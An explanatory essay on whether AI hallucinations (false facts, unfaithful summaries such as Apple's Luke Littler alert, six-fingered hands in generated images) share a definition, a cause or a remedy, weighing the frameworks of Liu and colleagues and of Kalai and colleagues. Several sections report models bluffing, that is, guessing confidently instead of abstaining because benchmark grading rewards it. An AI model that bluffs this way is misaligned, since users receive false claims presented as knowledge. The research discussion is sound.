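# Is AI hallucination one failure or several?

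## The errors called hallucination and the ways they could be the same

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the usual name for output that looks right but is wrong. People apply it to false statements in a chatbot's answers, summaries that depart from the source text, captions that name objects missing from the photograph, and generated pictures of hands with six fingers. Psychologists were already using the word for the perception of something that is not there. Researchers disagree about whether the AI errors have anything in common beyond the name. The answer matters because a laboratory that treats them as one failure will look for one way to measure it and one way to fix it.

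Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight language model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They requested a date only "if you know". In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. This kind of error is a *factual fabrication*, a fluent but false statement about the world with no source text behind it.

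A *faithfulness error* is output that contradicts or goes beyond the text, image or recording the model was given. Apple's AI software made one in January 2025, when it condensed a BBC story about the darts player Luke Littler winning a semi-final at the PDC World Championship into a notification that he had won the championship. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* pointed out that the final had not yet begun. Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025) dates the alert to 3 January and reports that Apple promised to update the feature within weeks.

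An image generator asked for a photograph of a person waving might produce convincing light and a convincing face, but a hand with six fingers. The extra finger is an *image artifact*, a structural fault not found in real pictures of the same kind. The birthday was wrong about the world and the alert about the article it summarised. The picture contains no sentence that could be false, but it is wrong about what hands look like.

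### How the models produce their output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, often with human ratings as the reward, so that the model follows instructions and works as an assistant. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, concludes that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

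When a model is asked for a day and a month, almost any date is a plausible continuation. "I don't know", an *abstention*, is also plausible, and training determines how probable it is relative to a guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" None abstained, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered with "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

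A document to be summarised becomes part of the string. Each new token depends on both the document and the model's *prior*, the probabilities it would assign from training alone, without the present input. Sports pages contain many sentences in which a named player wins a championship, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the wording of one BBC story will outweigh them. This may or may not be what went wrong with the Littler alert.

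*Diffusion models*, the type behind many image generators, work differently. In training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to estimate the noise. Mathematically, this amounts to learning the *score function*, the gradient of the log probability density, ∇ₓ log p(x). For a noisy picture x, the score gives the direction to change every pixel to make the result more probable as a picture. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and follows that direction in many small steps, with a written prompt influencing the direction. The whole image sharpens together, and no step checks the number of fingers, so a hand can end up with six where the learned score is slightly wrong.

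A *vision-language model* takes an image as input and produces text. Its image encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question to generate an answer token by token. If such a model mentions a refrigerator in a kitchen that has none, the encoder may have misread a cupboard, or the language model may have added the refrigerator because kitchens usually have one.

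### How the word spread

In computer vision, "hallucination" was once a favourable term. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, wrote a program to enlarge tiny, blurred faces such as a surveillance camera might capture. For each spot in the picture, the program found the training face that best matched the blur there and copied that face's fine detail. From an input of 12 by 16 pixels it could produce a face of 96 by 128, including eyes for which the input held almost no evidence. The method was meant to add pixels that were "in effect, hallucinated". The program beat a standard interpolation technique on faces but did worse on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because its prior assumptions about detail did not fit them.

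The use of "hallucination" to name a fault comes from machine translation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the current sense to translation research of the late 2010s, where the word meant a translation unrelated to its source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) treats "detached" hallucinations, which have no connection to the source sentence, as the most severe. Researchers could provoke such failures by misspelling a word or changing the capitalisation in the input. According to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summarising or question answering, possibly because translation is less open-ended. So faithfulness errors already differed considerably between tasks.

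Image captioning researchers began using the word at about the same time. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced a measure called CHAIR. One version takes the number of objects mentioned in a set of captions that are absent from the images, and divides it by the number of all objects mentioned. A caption that names four objects, one of them missing from the picture, scores a quarter.

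The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which most later work inherited, came from research on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four from computer systems and one from a journalist. Trained annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article did not support, and found such stretches in more than 70% of the system summaries. An *intrinsic* hallucination recombines material from the document into a claim the document does not support. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that is not in the document, such as the first name "Nigel", which a system gave to the politician Zac Goldsmith.

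Extrinsic additions can be true. One system dated the mayoral election to 2016, a year that the article didn't give but that was correct. The journalist's own summary also included it. Both summaries therefore contained a hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definition, though they argued that true additions are acceptable if they improve the summary. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

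Later authors redefined intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source and extrinsic errors as those that cannot be checked against it. This is now the standard reading, but it does not quite match the original, because the article about Khan neither confirmed nor denied that he had once been mayor. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues changed the definitions again. They call an error intrinsic when it contradicts the user's prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They call it extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or external reality, so a correct "2016" would not count.

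The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which it called the most inclusive and standard definition. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot that answers from its training has no provided source, and in everyday use the word's meaning changed from "unfaithful to the source" to "untrue".

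Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, reviewed definitions of the term while that change was under way. They searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023, and kept 333 of 3,753 records because they defined hallucination for language models. Of these, 88 were on academic work, 82 on health, 19 on summarisation and 4 on translation. They found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT. They concluded that there was no consistent definition, and that the features authors listed sometimes contradicted one another. The review also reports a psychiatric objection to the word, which is that AI has no senses with which to hallucinate and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia.

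The figure of 333 is imprecise because the review counted definitions that papers had only taken from other papers. It also counted a 2017 remark by the translation researchers Koehn and Knowles about fluent output unrelated to the input, though its own introduction says only that such remarks are "interpreted as" describing hallucination. The review's main finding does not depend on the exact number, and later work supports it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, also count answers as hallucinations if they are more specific than the image warrants. Under those rules, "This is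 a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, even if the beach is in Thailand.

### Four meanings of "the same failure"

Definitions of hallucination vary widely, so the question of whether it is one failure can mean more than one thing. Someone who asks it may want to know whether one definition fits every case. Liu and colleagues think one does. Under their definition, a model hallucinates when its output implies a claim that is false in the *reference world*, which is whatever an evaluation treats as the truth, whether that is a document, a database, an image or the real world.

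Someone else may be asking about *causes*, meaning whether one feature of the training data, the training objective or the way developers grade their models explains why these errors arise at all. A question about *mechanism* concerns what happens inside the trained model as it writes a wrong date or draws a sixth finger. Statistical theory and training experiments can bear on the cause, but to establish a mechanism researchers have to examine the model's internal activations and, ideally, alter them to see whether the error goes away. An engineer may care only about the *remedy*, and ask whether one intervention reduces all the errors together.

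Doctors face the same four questions and routinely give different answers to them for a single condition. Anaemia has one definition, too little haemoglobin in the blood, but several causes, including iron deficiency, vitamin B12 deficiency and internal bleeding. A single cause can also work through more than one mechanism. Malaria causes anaemia both by destroying red blood cells and by slowing the bone marrow's production of new ones.

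Problems that share a mechanism can still need different remedies, as fevers do. In fevers with very different causes, chemical signals raise the temperature that the brain works to maintain. But if the cause is a bacterial infection, the doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and if it is a medicine, the doctor stops the medicine.

A shared remedy does not show a shared cause either. Paracetamol lowers fevers of many origins, and a transfusion raises haemoglobin in anaemias that have little else in common. Similarly, a human editor who checked every notification and picture before release would catch both Littler's premature title and the sixth finger, but that would not show that the same process produced both errors.

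A yes to any of the four questions about the AI errors therefore needs its own evidence. A shared definition is the easiest to find. "Output that is wrong" covers the birthday, the alert and the hand, but it also covers spelling mistakes, so a useful definition has to be narrower. Even a single type of error may need more than one remedy. Kim and colleagues found that rephrasing the question or changing the settings for picking tokens corrected some confident wrong answers to factual questions, while others persisted through every variation they tried. A better prompt may be enough to fix the first kind, but the second probably needs outside information or retraining.

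The answer may also differ from pair to pair. Next-token prediction produced both the birthday and the Littler alert, and they could share a mechanism that a diffusion model drawing a hand does not have. Both are also statements, but it is not obvious that a picture of an imaginary person waving states anything.

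## The view that all hallucinations meet one definition

The most developed case for treating hallucination as one thing rests on a definition that Liu and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They think the field has too many definitions, each written for one task, and that most assume a source of truth without naming it. Someone who studies summaries checks them against the original document, while someone who tests a chatbot's general knowledge checks its answers against the real world. Both report hallucination rates, but the same sentence could count as an error in one study and not in the other. Liu and colleagues make the source of truth a variable in their definition, so that the older definitions become special cases of it.

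### The parts of the definition

For an input x and an output y, the definition uses five components:

- The *reference world*, W, is what the evaluation treats as true. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is a set of possible states of the world, H is a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is a set of rules about which states and histories can occur together.
- The *view*, V, is the part of W that the model has access to when it receives x.
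- The *conflict policy*, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. For example, a database might override the text of the prompt.
- The *claims*, C(y), are the separate factual statements that a user can find in y.
- The *truth function*, T, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given W and P.

An output y is a hallucination, relative to W and P, if and only if C(y) contains at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false.

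A single false claim makes an output a hallucination, however many true claims surround it. A claim whose truth W does not settle is "unknown" and does not count. V does not appear in the final condition, so a model can hallucinate about something it could not look up. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model without any documents answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. V is empty, but the claim is still false according to the official records. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday are hallucinations for the same reason.

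### Worked cases

Fiction shows why W has to be a variable. Suppose a chatbot says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The claim is true if W is the world of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, but it is false, and therefore a hallucination, if W is the real London of the 1890s, where no such detective lived. To judge the output, we have to know whether the user was asking about the stories or about history.

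Liu and colleagues illustrate hallucination in summaries with an invented article about a company called TechCorp. In the article, TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected, and the chief executive blamed supply chains. The model's summary gives the revenue correctly, but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. W is the article, and under P no outside knowledge can override it, so both additions are false. Apple's alert about Luke Littler is false in the same way relative to the BBC's story. If the reporter had made a mistake and TechCorp had beaten expectations, the summary's claim would be true in the real world but still false relative to the article.

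The definition also covers actions. In another example, a user tells a web agent (a model that operates a browser) to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent issues a command to click "submit-btn". Liu and colleagues take this command to imply that such a button exists, which is false according to the page's code. An agent that recognised both buttons but clicked the wrong one would have made a planning error rather than a hallucination.

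Holding W fixed is not always easy. Another example from Liu and colleagues concerns Freedonia, a country invented for the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The model has retrieved a page explaining that Freedonia is fictional and so has no real capital, but it answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false, and the population as unknown because nobody knows it in the fictional world. But they judged the capital by the real world, and by that standard the population is false too.

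The label "unknown" also limits how many older definitions the new one covers. Maynez and colleagues counted a correct "2016" as a hallucination because the article did not give the year. With the article as W, the year is unknown rather than false. The beach in Thailand is also unknown, although the rules of *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* generally count a fact as a hallucination if the image cannot confirm it. Liu and colleagues could reach both verdicts by adding a rule to R that whatever the source omits is false, but this is a substantial extra assumption, and it makes a correct date "false".

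A rival definition handles unsupported claims more directly. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, an output y from a model f is a hallucination if

p_v(y | x_input, x_external, f) < ε.

Here v is a check of the output against the input, external knowledge or both, and ε is a threshold. An unsupported output can fail this check even if nothing contradicts it. But the formula doesn't specify which sources v uses or what happens when they disagree. W and P are meant to make those choices explicit.

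### The same definition for pictures

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies one definition both to models that describe images and to models that generate them from written prompts. It defines hallucination as any inconsistency between the generated content and either the input or established world knowledge. Output is inconsistent with the input when a model describes apples as peaches, or draws pears when the prompt asks for peaches. It is inconsistent with world knowledge when a model identifies the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids, or generates a picture in which a laser beam enters glass without bending.

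This definition is simpler than Liu and colleagues', but it has trouble when the input and world knowledge disagree. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a hand with six fingers. A picture with six fingers contradicts common knowledge, and one with five contradicts the prompt, so the definition counts both as hallucinations. A conflict policy solves the problem by letting the prompt override common knowledge. Deciding whether a faithful summary of a false article is a hallucination also requires a policy.

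Surveys also differ on whether ignoring the prompt counts as hallucination. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses "hallucination" for pictures that conflict with facts or common sense, but not for those that merely fail to match the prompt. By that definition, the pears are probably just a failure to follow instructions.

### Bluffing

Liu and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for cases in which the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They exclude planning errors, as well as errors of incentive, in which training or the prompt has led the model to answer confidently even though it may register its own uncertainty.

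However, their formal definition does not exclude bluffs. It refers only to the output's claims and whether they are true, and has no term for the model's internal state or the cause of the error. Two models could both give 15 June as Kalai's birthday for different reasons. One might have learned the wrong date from a web page. The other might have learned no date and guessed because its training rewarded guessing over abstaining, the incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame. The outputs are identical, so the definition has to classify them the same way, although Liu and colleagues' commentary would exclude the guess.

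Another passage in their paper fits the formal definition better than the commentary. It accepts that a model with an excellent internal world model can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it has only partial information, and that a model with a poor one can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. This is hard to reconcile with their central claim that hallucination is inaccurate internal world modelling. They could answer that hallucination depends on the world an output implies, whatever the model represents internally. But a bluff about a birthday implies a false world just as much as a sincere mistake does.

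One repair would be to require the false claim to come from an error in the model's internal representation. The definition would then match the commentary, but researchers would have to examine the model's activations to apply it, rather than compare outputs with a reference, and many familiar hallucinations might turn out to be guesses. The other repair is to drop the exclusion and count every false claim. This seems better, because Liu and colleagues want benchmarks that label hallucinations automatically, and those can only work from outputs. The drawback is that "inaccurate world modelling" then becomes a hypothesis about why hallucinations happen rather than part of the definition.

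They do have a good reason to distinguish a model's accuracy from how readily it abstains. Suppose a payment page has a "Submit" button, but the agent's internal model of the page lacks it. A well-calibrated agent, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, may say that it does not know how to proceed, in which case it makes no false claim but the payment still fails.

### Whether a picture makes a claim

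Liu and colleagues wrote their definition for language models, and none of their examples is a generated picture. To apply the definition to the six-fingered hand, someone has to decide what claims to extract from the picture. Liu and colleagues concede that even for text, the benchmark's designer chooses how to extract the claims.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 400 outputs from models that caption images or answer questions about them, and 220 pictures from the image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. For the captions and answers, they used ChatGPT to split the model's text into claims, which annotators compared with the image and with world knowledge. For the generated pictures, they split the user's prompt into claims instead, and annotators checked whether the picture conflicted with those claims or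 with world knowledge. With GPT-4V as judge, their automatic detector labelled 82% of the claims correctly for captions and answers and 86% for generated pictures, so one procedure can serve both tasks.

But for generated pictures, the claims come from the input x, whereas Liu and colleagues' definition requires claims expressed in the output y. The prompt "A photograph of a person waving" yields the claims that there is a person and that the person is waving, and a picture of someone waving a six-fingered hand satisfies both. Without a prompt, there are no claims, so no picture could be a hallucination. The text-to-image benchmarks that Chen, Min and colleagues list all start from a prompt, and only three of the eleven entries also test world knowledge.

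Checking for additions to the prompt does not solve the problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes tests for concepts missing from the picture and for concepts in the picture that the prompt did not mention. Almost every picture would fail the second test if it were applied literally, because even a picture of a person waving needs hair, clothes and a background that the prompt did not specify.

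The alternative is to find the claim in the picture itself. Grzankowski (2015), in *Pictures have propositional content*, argues that a picture conveys a proposition, which is something a sentence can express and that can be true or false. Other philosophers deny this, partly because of how negation works in pictures. If Grzankowski is right, the picture might convey that someone is waving a six-fingered hand. That is not obviously false, since some people are born with six fingers. It would be false of a particular person with five fingers on that hand, but if the person is imaginary, the evaluator has no real hand to check.

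Someone could also use the picture to make a general claim about what human hands look like. In an anatomy textbook, a sixth finger would be an error even if the drawing portrayed nobody in particular, but on a greeting card the same drawing would make no claim about anatomy. People can also make false assertions with accurate, unedited pictures, as Lewerentz and Viebahn discuss in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*. Someone who posts a genuine photograph of last year's flood as news of today's makes a false claim through their use of the photograph.

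An ordinary picture of someone waving contains no verdict on a claim. Image generators can produce a picture that does, but the benchmark *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) had to ask for one explicitly. It gave three generators, GPT-Image-2, Grok Imagen 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Flash, a factual claim and asked them to judge it in a single image, and not to "merely illustrate the claim without taking a position". Software read any text in the picture, and the language model GPT-5.4 used the text and the picture to determine the verdict. The generators usually wrote their verdicts clearly enough to read.

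A defender of the single definition could appeal to the "Submit" case. If a click implies that a button exists, perhaps a realistic picture implies that a camera could have taken it. But the click fails because the button does not exist, so its false claim helps explain the failure. A camera could photograph a real six-fingered hand, yet a generated picture of one would still be faulty if the user had asked only for a person waving. The fault seems to be that six-fingered hands are very rare and nothing in the prompt called for one. An evaluator could add "hands have five fingers" to R and so judge the picture false, but the claim would then come from the evaluator rather than the picture, and every other artifact would need a similar rule.

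### How much the shared formula explains

For text, the definition covers almost any factual error, which may make it too broad. In one of Liu and colleagues' chess examples, a model says that White can capture Black's queen in one move, although a pawn is in the way. This is a hallucination if W is the board and the rules of chess, but most people would call it an ordinary mistake if a beginner said it. A wrong sum also qualifies if W includes arithmetic. The definition doesn't require the error to be plausible or confident, although many of the papers in Kim and colleagues' audit defined hallucination that way.

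W can also vary so much that two evaluations reach opposite verdicts on the same output. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record. The paper defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data do not support. Read literally, this definition counts a true statement absent from the data as a hallucination, but not a falsehood repeated from the data. An evaluation against the real world would reverse both verdicts. Liu and colleagues' framework can describe either evaluation, so two researchers could both accept it and still disagree about which outputs are hallucinations.

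Liu and colleagues accept some of this. They say that open-ended questions have no single complete reference world, and that W should usually be a limited, dated source such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The evaluation then measures consistency with that source rather than absolute truth. This is reasonable for comparing systems, but it does not show that the errors are alike, just as having one definition of anaemia does not mean every case has the same cause.

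A practical objection is that each task already has its own methods, which advanced without an agreed definition. Developers measure how faithful summarisers are to the source, use retrieval to fetch relevant documents for models answering factual questions, and use software to check whether agents' actions are valid. Liu and colleagues reply that a common framework helps researchers predict which methods will carry over to other tasks. In their account, retrieval greatly reduces errors on factual questions because W consists of documents, but it barely helps with running code, where W is the state of the program. It also does little when the answer has to be inferred, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. The framework also explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about the world, since the two tests use different reference worlds.

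These explanations give engineers a reason to state W, V and P even if hallucination is not one phenomenon. But they all depend on differences between reference worlds, so someone who believes in several kinds of hallucination could accept every explanation and use W to tell the kinds apart. Liu and colleagues describe their project as complementary to research on mechanisms, because it settles what counts as a hallucination before anyone asks why it occurs. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *HalluWorld*, on the definition and report that their results suggest "qualitatively distinct failure modes" behind different hallucinations.

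## The view that they share one statistical cause

Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't explain why models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues propose a cause in a paper released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining would lead a language model to make false statements even if everything in its training data were true. In their account, later training fails to remove these errors because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

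### From judging to writing

The first half of the argument links writing a valid text to judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove, roughly, that a well-fitted model that is bad at judging must also be bad at writing.

The proof has to assume a well-fitted model and show that its errors come from that fit, because some models never err. One that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. But both are poor models of language, since they assign no probability to most of what people write.

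Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E). For hallucinations, E contains the texts with at least one plausible falsehood. The proof works for any division of X into V and E, so it does not depend on how hallucination is defined. The training texts come from a distribution p that contains no errors, and the trained model is another distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

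The judging task is the *Is-It-Valid* test. Half of its examples are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. To use a language model as the judge, we apply a threshold to its own probabilities. It accepts a text x if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong, then

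err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability p̂ gives to the texts above the threshold and the total p gives them.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, that error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model must write it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on texts at or below this threshold as p does. Valid texts can take up only a little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

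Suppose a person's birthday is absent from the training data and the model has to name a date. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the true birthday, which makes up half the test. The judge's error rate, err_iiv, is therefore 1/2. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

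Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. If δ were not zero, we could lower the loss by multiplying every probability above the threshold by a suitable factor and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. Training should find such a simple improvement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards.

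A judge could also learn from labelled errors, which ordinary pretraining does not provide. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that a detector cannot identify hallucinations automatically if it learns only from correct examples, but that detection becomes possible once experts supply labelled errors.

### Facts that appear once

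The theorem predicts errors only where judging is hard. The clearest case is what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. A person's name does not reveal their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date cannot work it out.

Suppose the training data consist of N examples, each a question with either its answer or an abstention. A question is a *singleton* if the data answer it exactly once. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. If later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, then with at least 99% probability

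err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

A model might be trained on 100 million examples about birthdays. In 20 million of them, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data, perhaps because the only source is an obituary. The others concern people like Einstein, whose birthdays appear many times. The singleton rate is then 0.20, and subtracting the next two terms, about 0.005 and 0.015, leaves 0.18. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore almost certainly give a wrong date for at least 18% of birthday questions. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and this minimum falls below 8%.

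The bound applies even to a model that remembers every fact it has seen only once. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data, so it gets all 20 million one-off birthdays right. It still errs on about 20% of questions, because it has to guess about people whose birthdays never appeared. Kalai and colleagues use the singletons only to estimate how often such people will come up, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a naturalist's net are the only ones of their species in the net, the next butterfly has roughly a one in five chance of belonging to a species not yet caught.

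Adding abstentions to the training data does not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the writers in its data do on questions of that kind, but those writers decline to give a birthday for reasons unrelated to what the model has seen.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. They found that the weights on the singleton rate and on miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. Kalai and colleagues consider the results largely supportive, but nobody could use them to calculate a chatbot's error rate from a count of singletons. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an extra assumption about how probability is spread over the facts, the 2024 bound gives no information once the training corpus is large enough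 compared with the set of unseen facts.

### Why later training leaves the errors in place

Post-training does not have to preserve calibration, so it could teach a model to abstain whenever it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while an abstention scores zero. Under this grading, a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining, however unsure it is.

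If the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is three points, and the guess at the birthday has an expected score of almost minus three. Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to state such a rule in the question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine generally give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric seems to give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, and a fair answer with some hallucinations a 5 or 6. Developers choose training methods and models partly by scores like these. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than its GPT-5-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

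The incentive argument adds a second cause. Pretraining explains why the model gives probability to false dates, and grading explains why the finished assistant names one instead of abstaining. The evidence for the second cause is less direct. Kalai and colleagues show that the benchmarks reward guessing, but they did not train the same model under two grading schemes to measure how much of its guessing comes from grading.

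### One theorem, several causes

The theorem applies to every kind of error, so it does not single out hallucinations as a distinct kind. It also explains why spelling mistakes are rare, since spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

This view also allows judging to be hard for different reasons in different cases. Kalai and colleagues list several reasons besides arbitrary facts, and the first is a poor model. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two, so it must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and each prompt is equally likely, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

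They explain DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" similarly. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and reliably gets the count right.

Some questions require too much computation to answer. No efficient method is known for decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key, so a model that offers a decryption will almost always be wrong. Other questions differ too much from the training data. For example, a model that has often seen the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may do worse on an unfamiliar variant. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data. Kalai and colleagues do not treat this last cause formally, and their theorem assumes error-free data.

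Chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, and the singleton account does not explain this well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear in many places and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which would make invented references another case of a poor model.

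*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes DeepSeek-V3's errors about the birthday and the letter count to different causes. Reasoning would not reveal a date that the model had never seen, and a web search would probably not help it count letters. In both cases the model cannot tell valid outputs from errors, but the reason still has to be found, as it does when a patient is diagnosed with anaemia.

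### A summary that contradicts its source

Apple's alert about Luke Littler is harder to explain this way, because the article contained the fact that the alert got wrong. The theorem does have a version for prompts. If c is an article with a request to summarise it, V_c is the set of faithful summaries and E_c the set of plausible unfaithful ones, and the bound becomes

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ.

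The theorem formally covers summaries, but it explains little about this one. The judge in the Is-It-Valid test is the model's own probabilities with a threshold. If Apple's software was likely to write that Littler had won the championship, it gave that sentence a high probability. The test counts a high enough probability as a misjudgement, so citing the misjudgement only restates the error. The alert still needs an independent explanation. The birthday error has one, since no algorithm could have learned the date from the data, and so does the letter-count error, since the model's text is divided into tokens.

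A model might even say, when asked, that the alert contradicts the article. It would still count as a bad judge under the theorem, which measures judgment only by how likely the model is to write the sentence.

The correction term can also be so large that the bound is useless. It divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A long article has an enormous number of faithful summaries, and a question about someone's birthday has only 364 wrong answers, so a mixture of the two can make the term this large.

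The assumption of error-free training data is also harder to defend for summaries. In Maynez and colleagues' study, a journalist's summary added the year of the mayoral election, which was not in the source. A system trained on many summaries like this would learn to add outside details. This could explain additions like the year, but not a summary that turns a semi-final into a final. The incentive argument also explains less about summaries, because a request for a summary rarely offers the choice between answering and abstaining, although the system can leave out a doubtful detail.

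### Whether the theorem extends to pictures

The proof doesn't require the outputs to be sentences. Kalai and colleagues present it as a result about fitting probability distributions in general, and they note in the *Nature* version that tokens can also represent images. Digital pictures of a fixed size form a finite set, so we could let V be the pictures of correctly structured hands and E the plausible pictures of hands with faults, and the inequality would still hold.

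However, nobody seems to have published a version of the theorem for image generators, and the inequality alone would not explain much. Nobody knows whether |V|/|E| is small for pictures, since both sets are enormous. The argument that training makes δ small relies on the cross-entropy loss, so it suits image generators that predict tokens. A diffusion model instead learns to estimate noise, a related but different objective, and someone would have to show that this produces the same kind of calibration.

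More basically, the number of fingers on a hand is not an arbitrary fact. Training pictures repeat it constantly, so the singleton rate gives no reason to expect a sixth finger. The nearest equivalent to the birthday is a portrait of an obscure person who does not appear in the training pictures, since any face the model produces will almost certainly be wrong. The sixth finger would have to come from a poor model, and that explanation again does not identify the particular cause.

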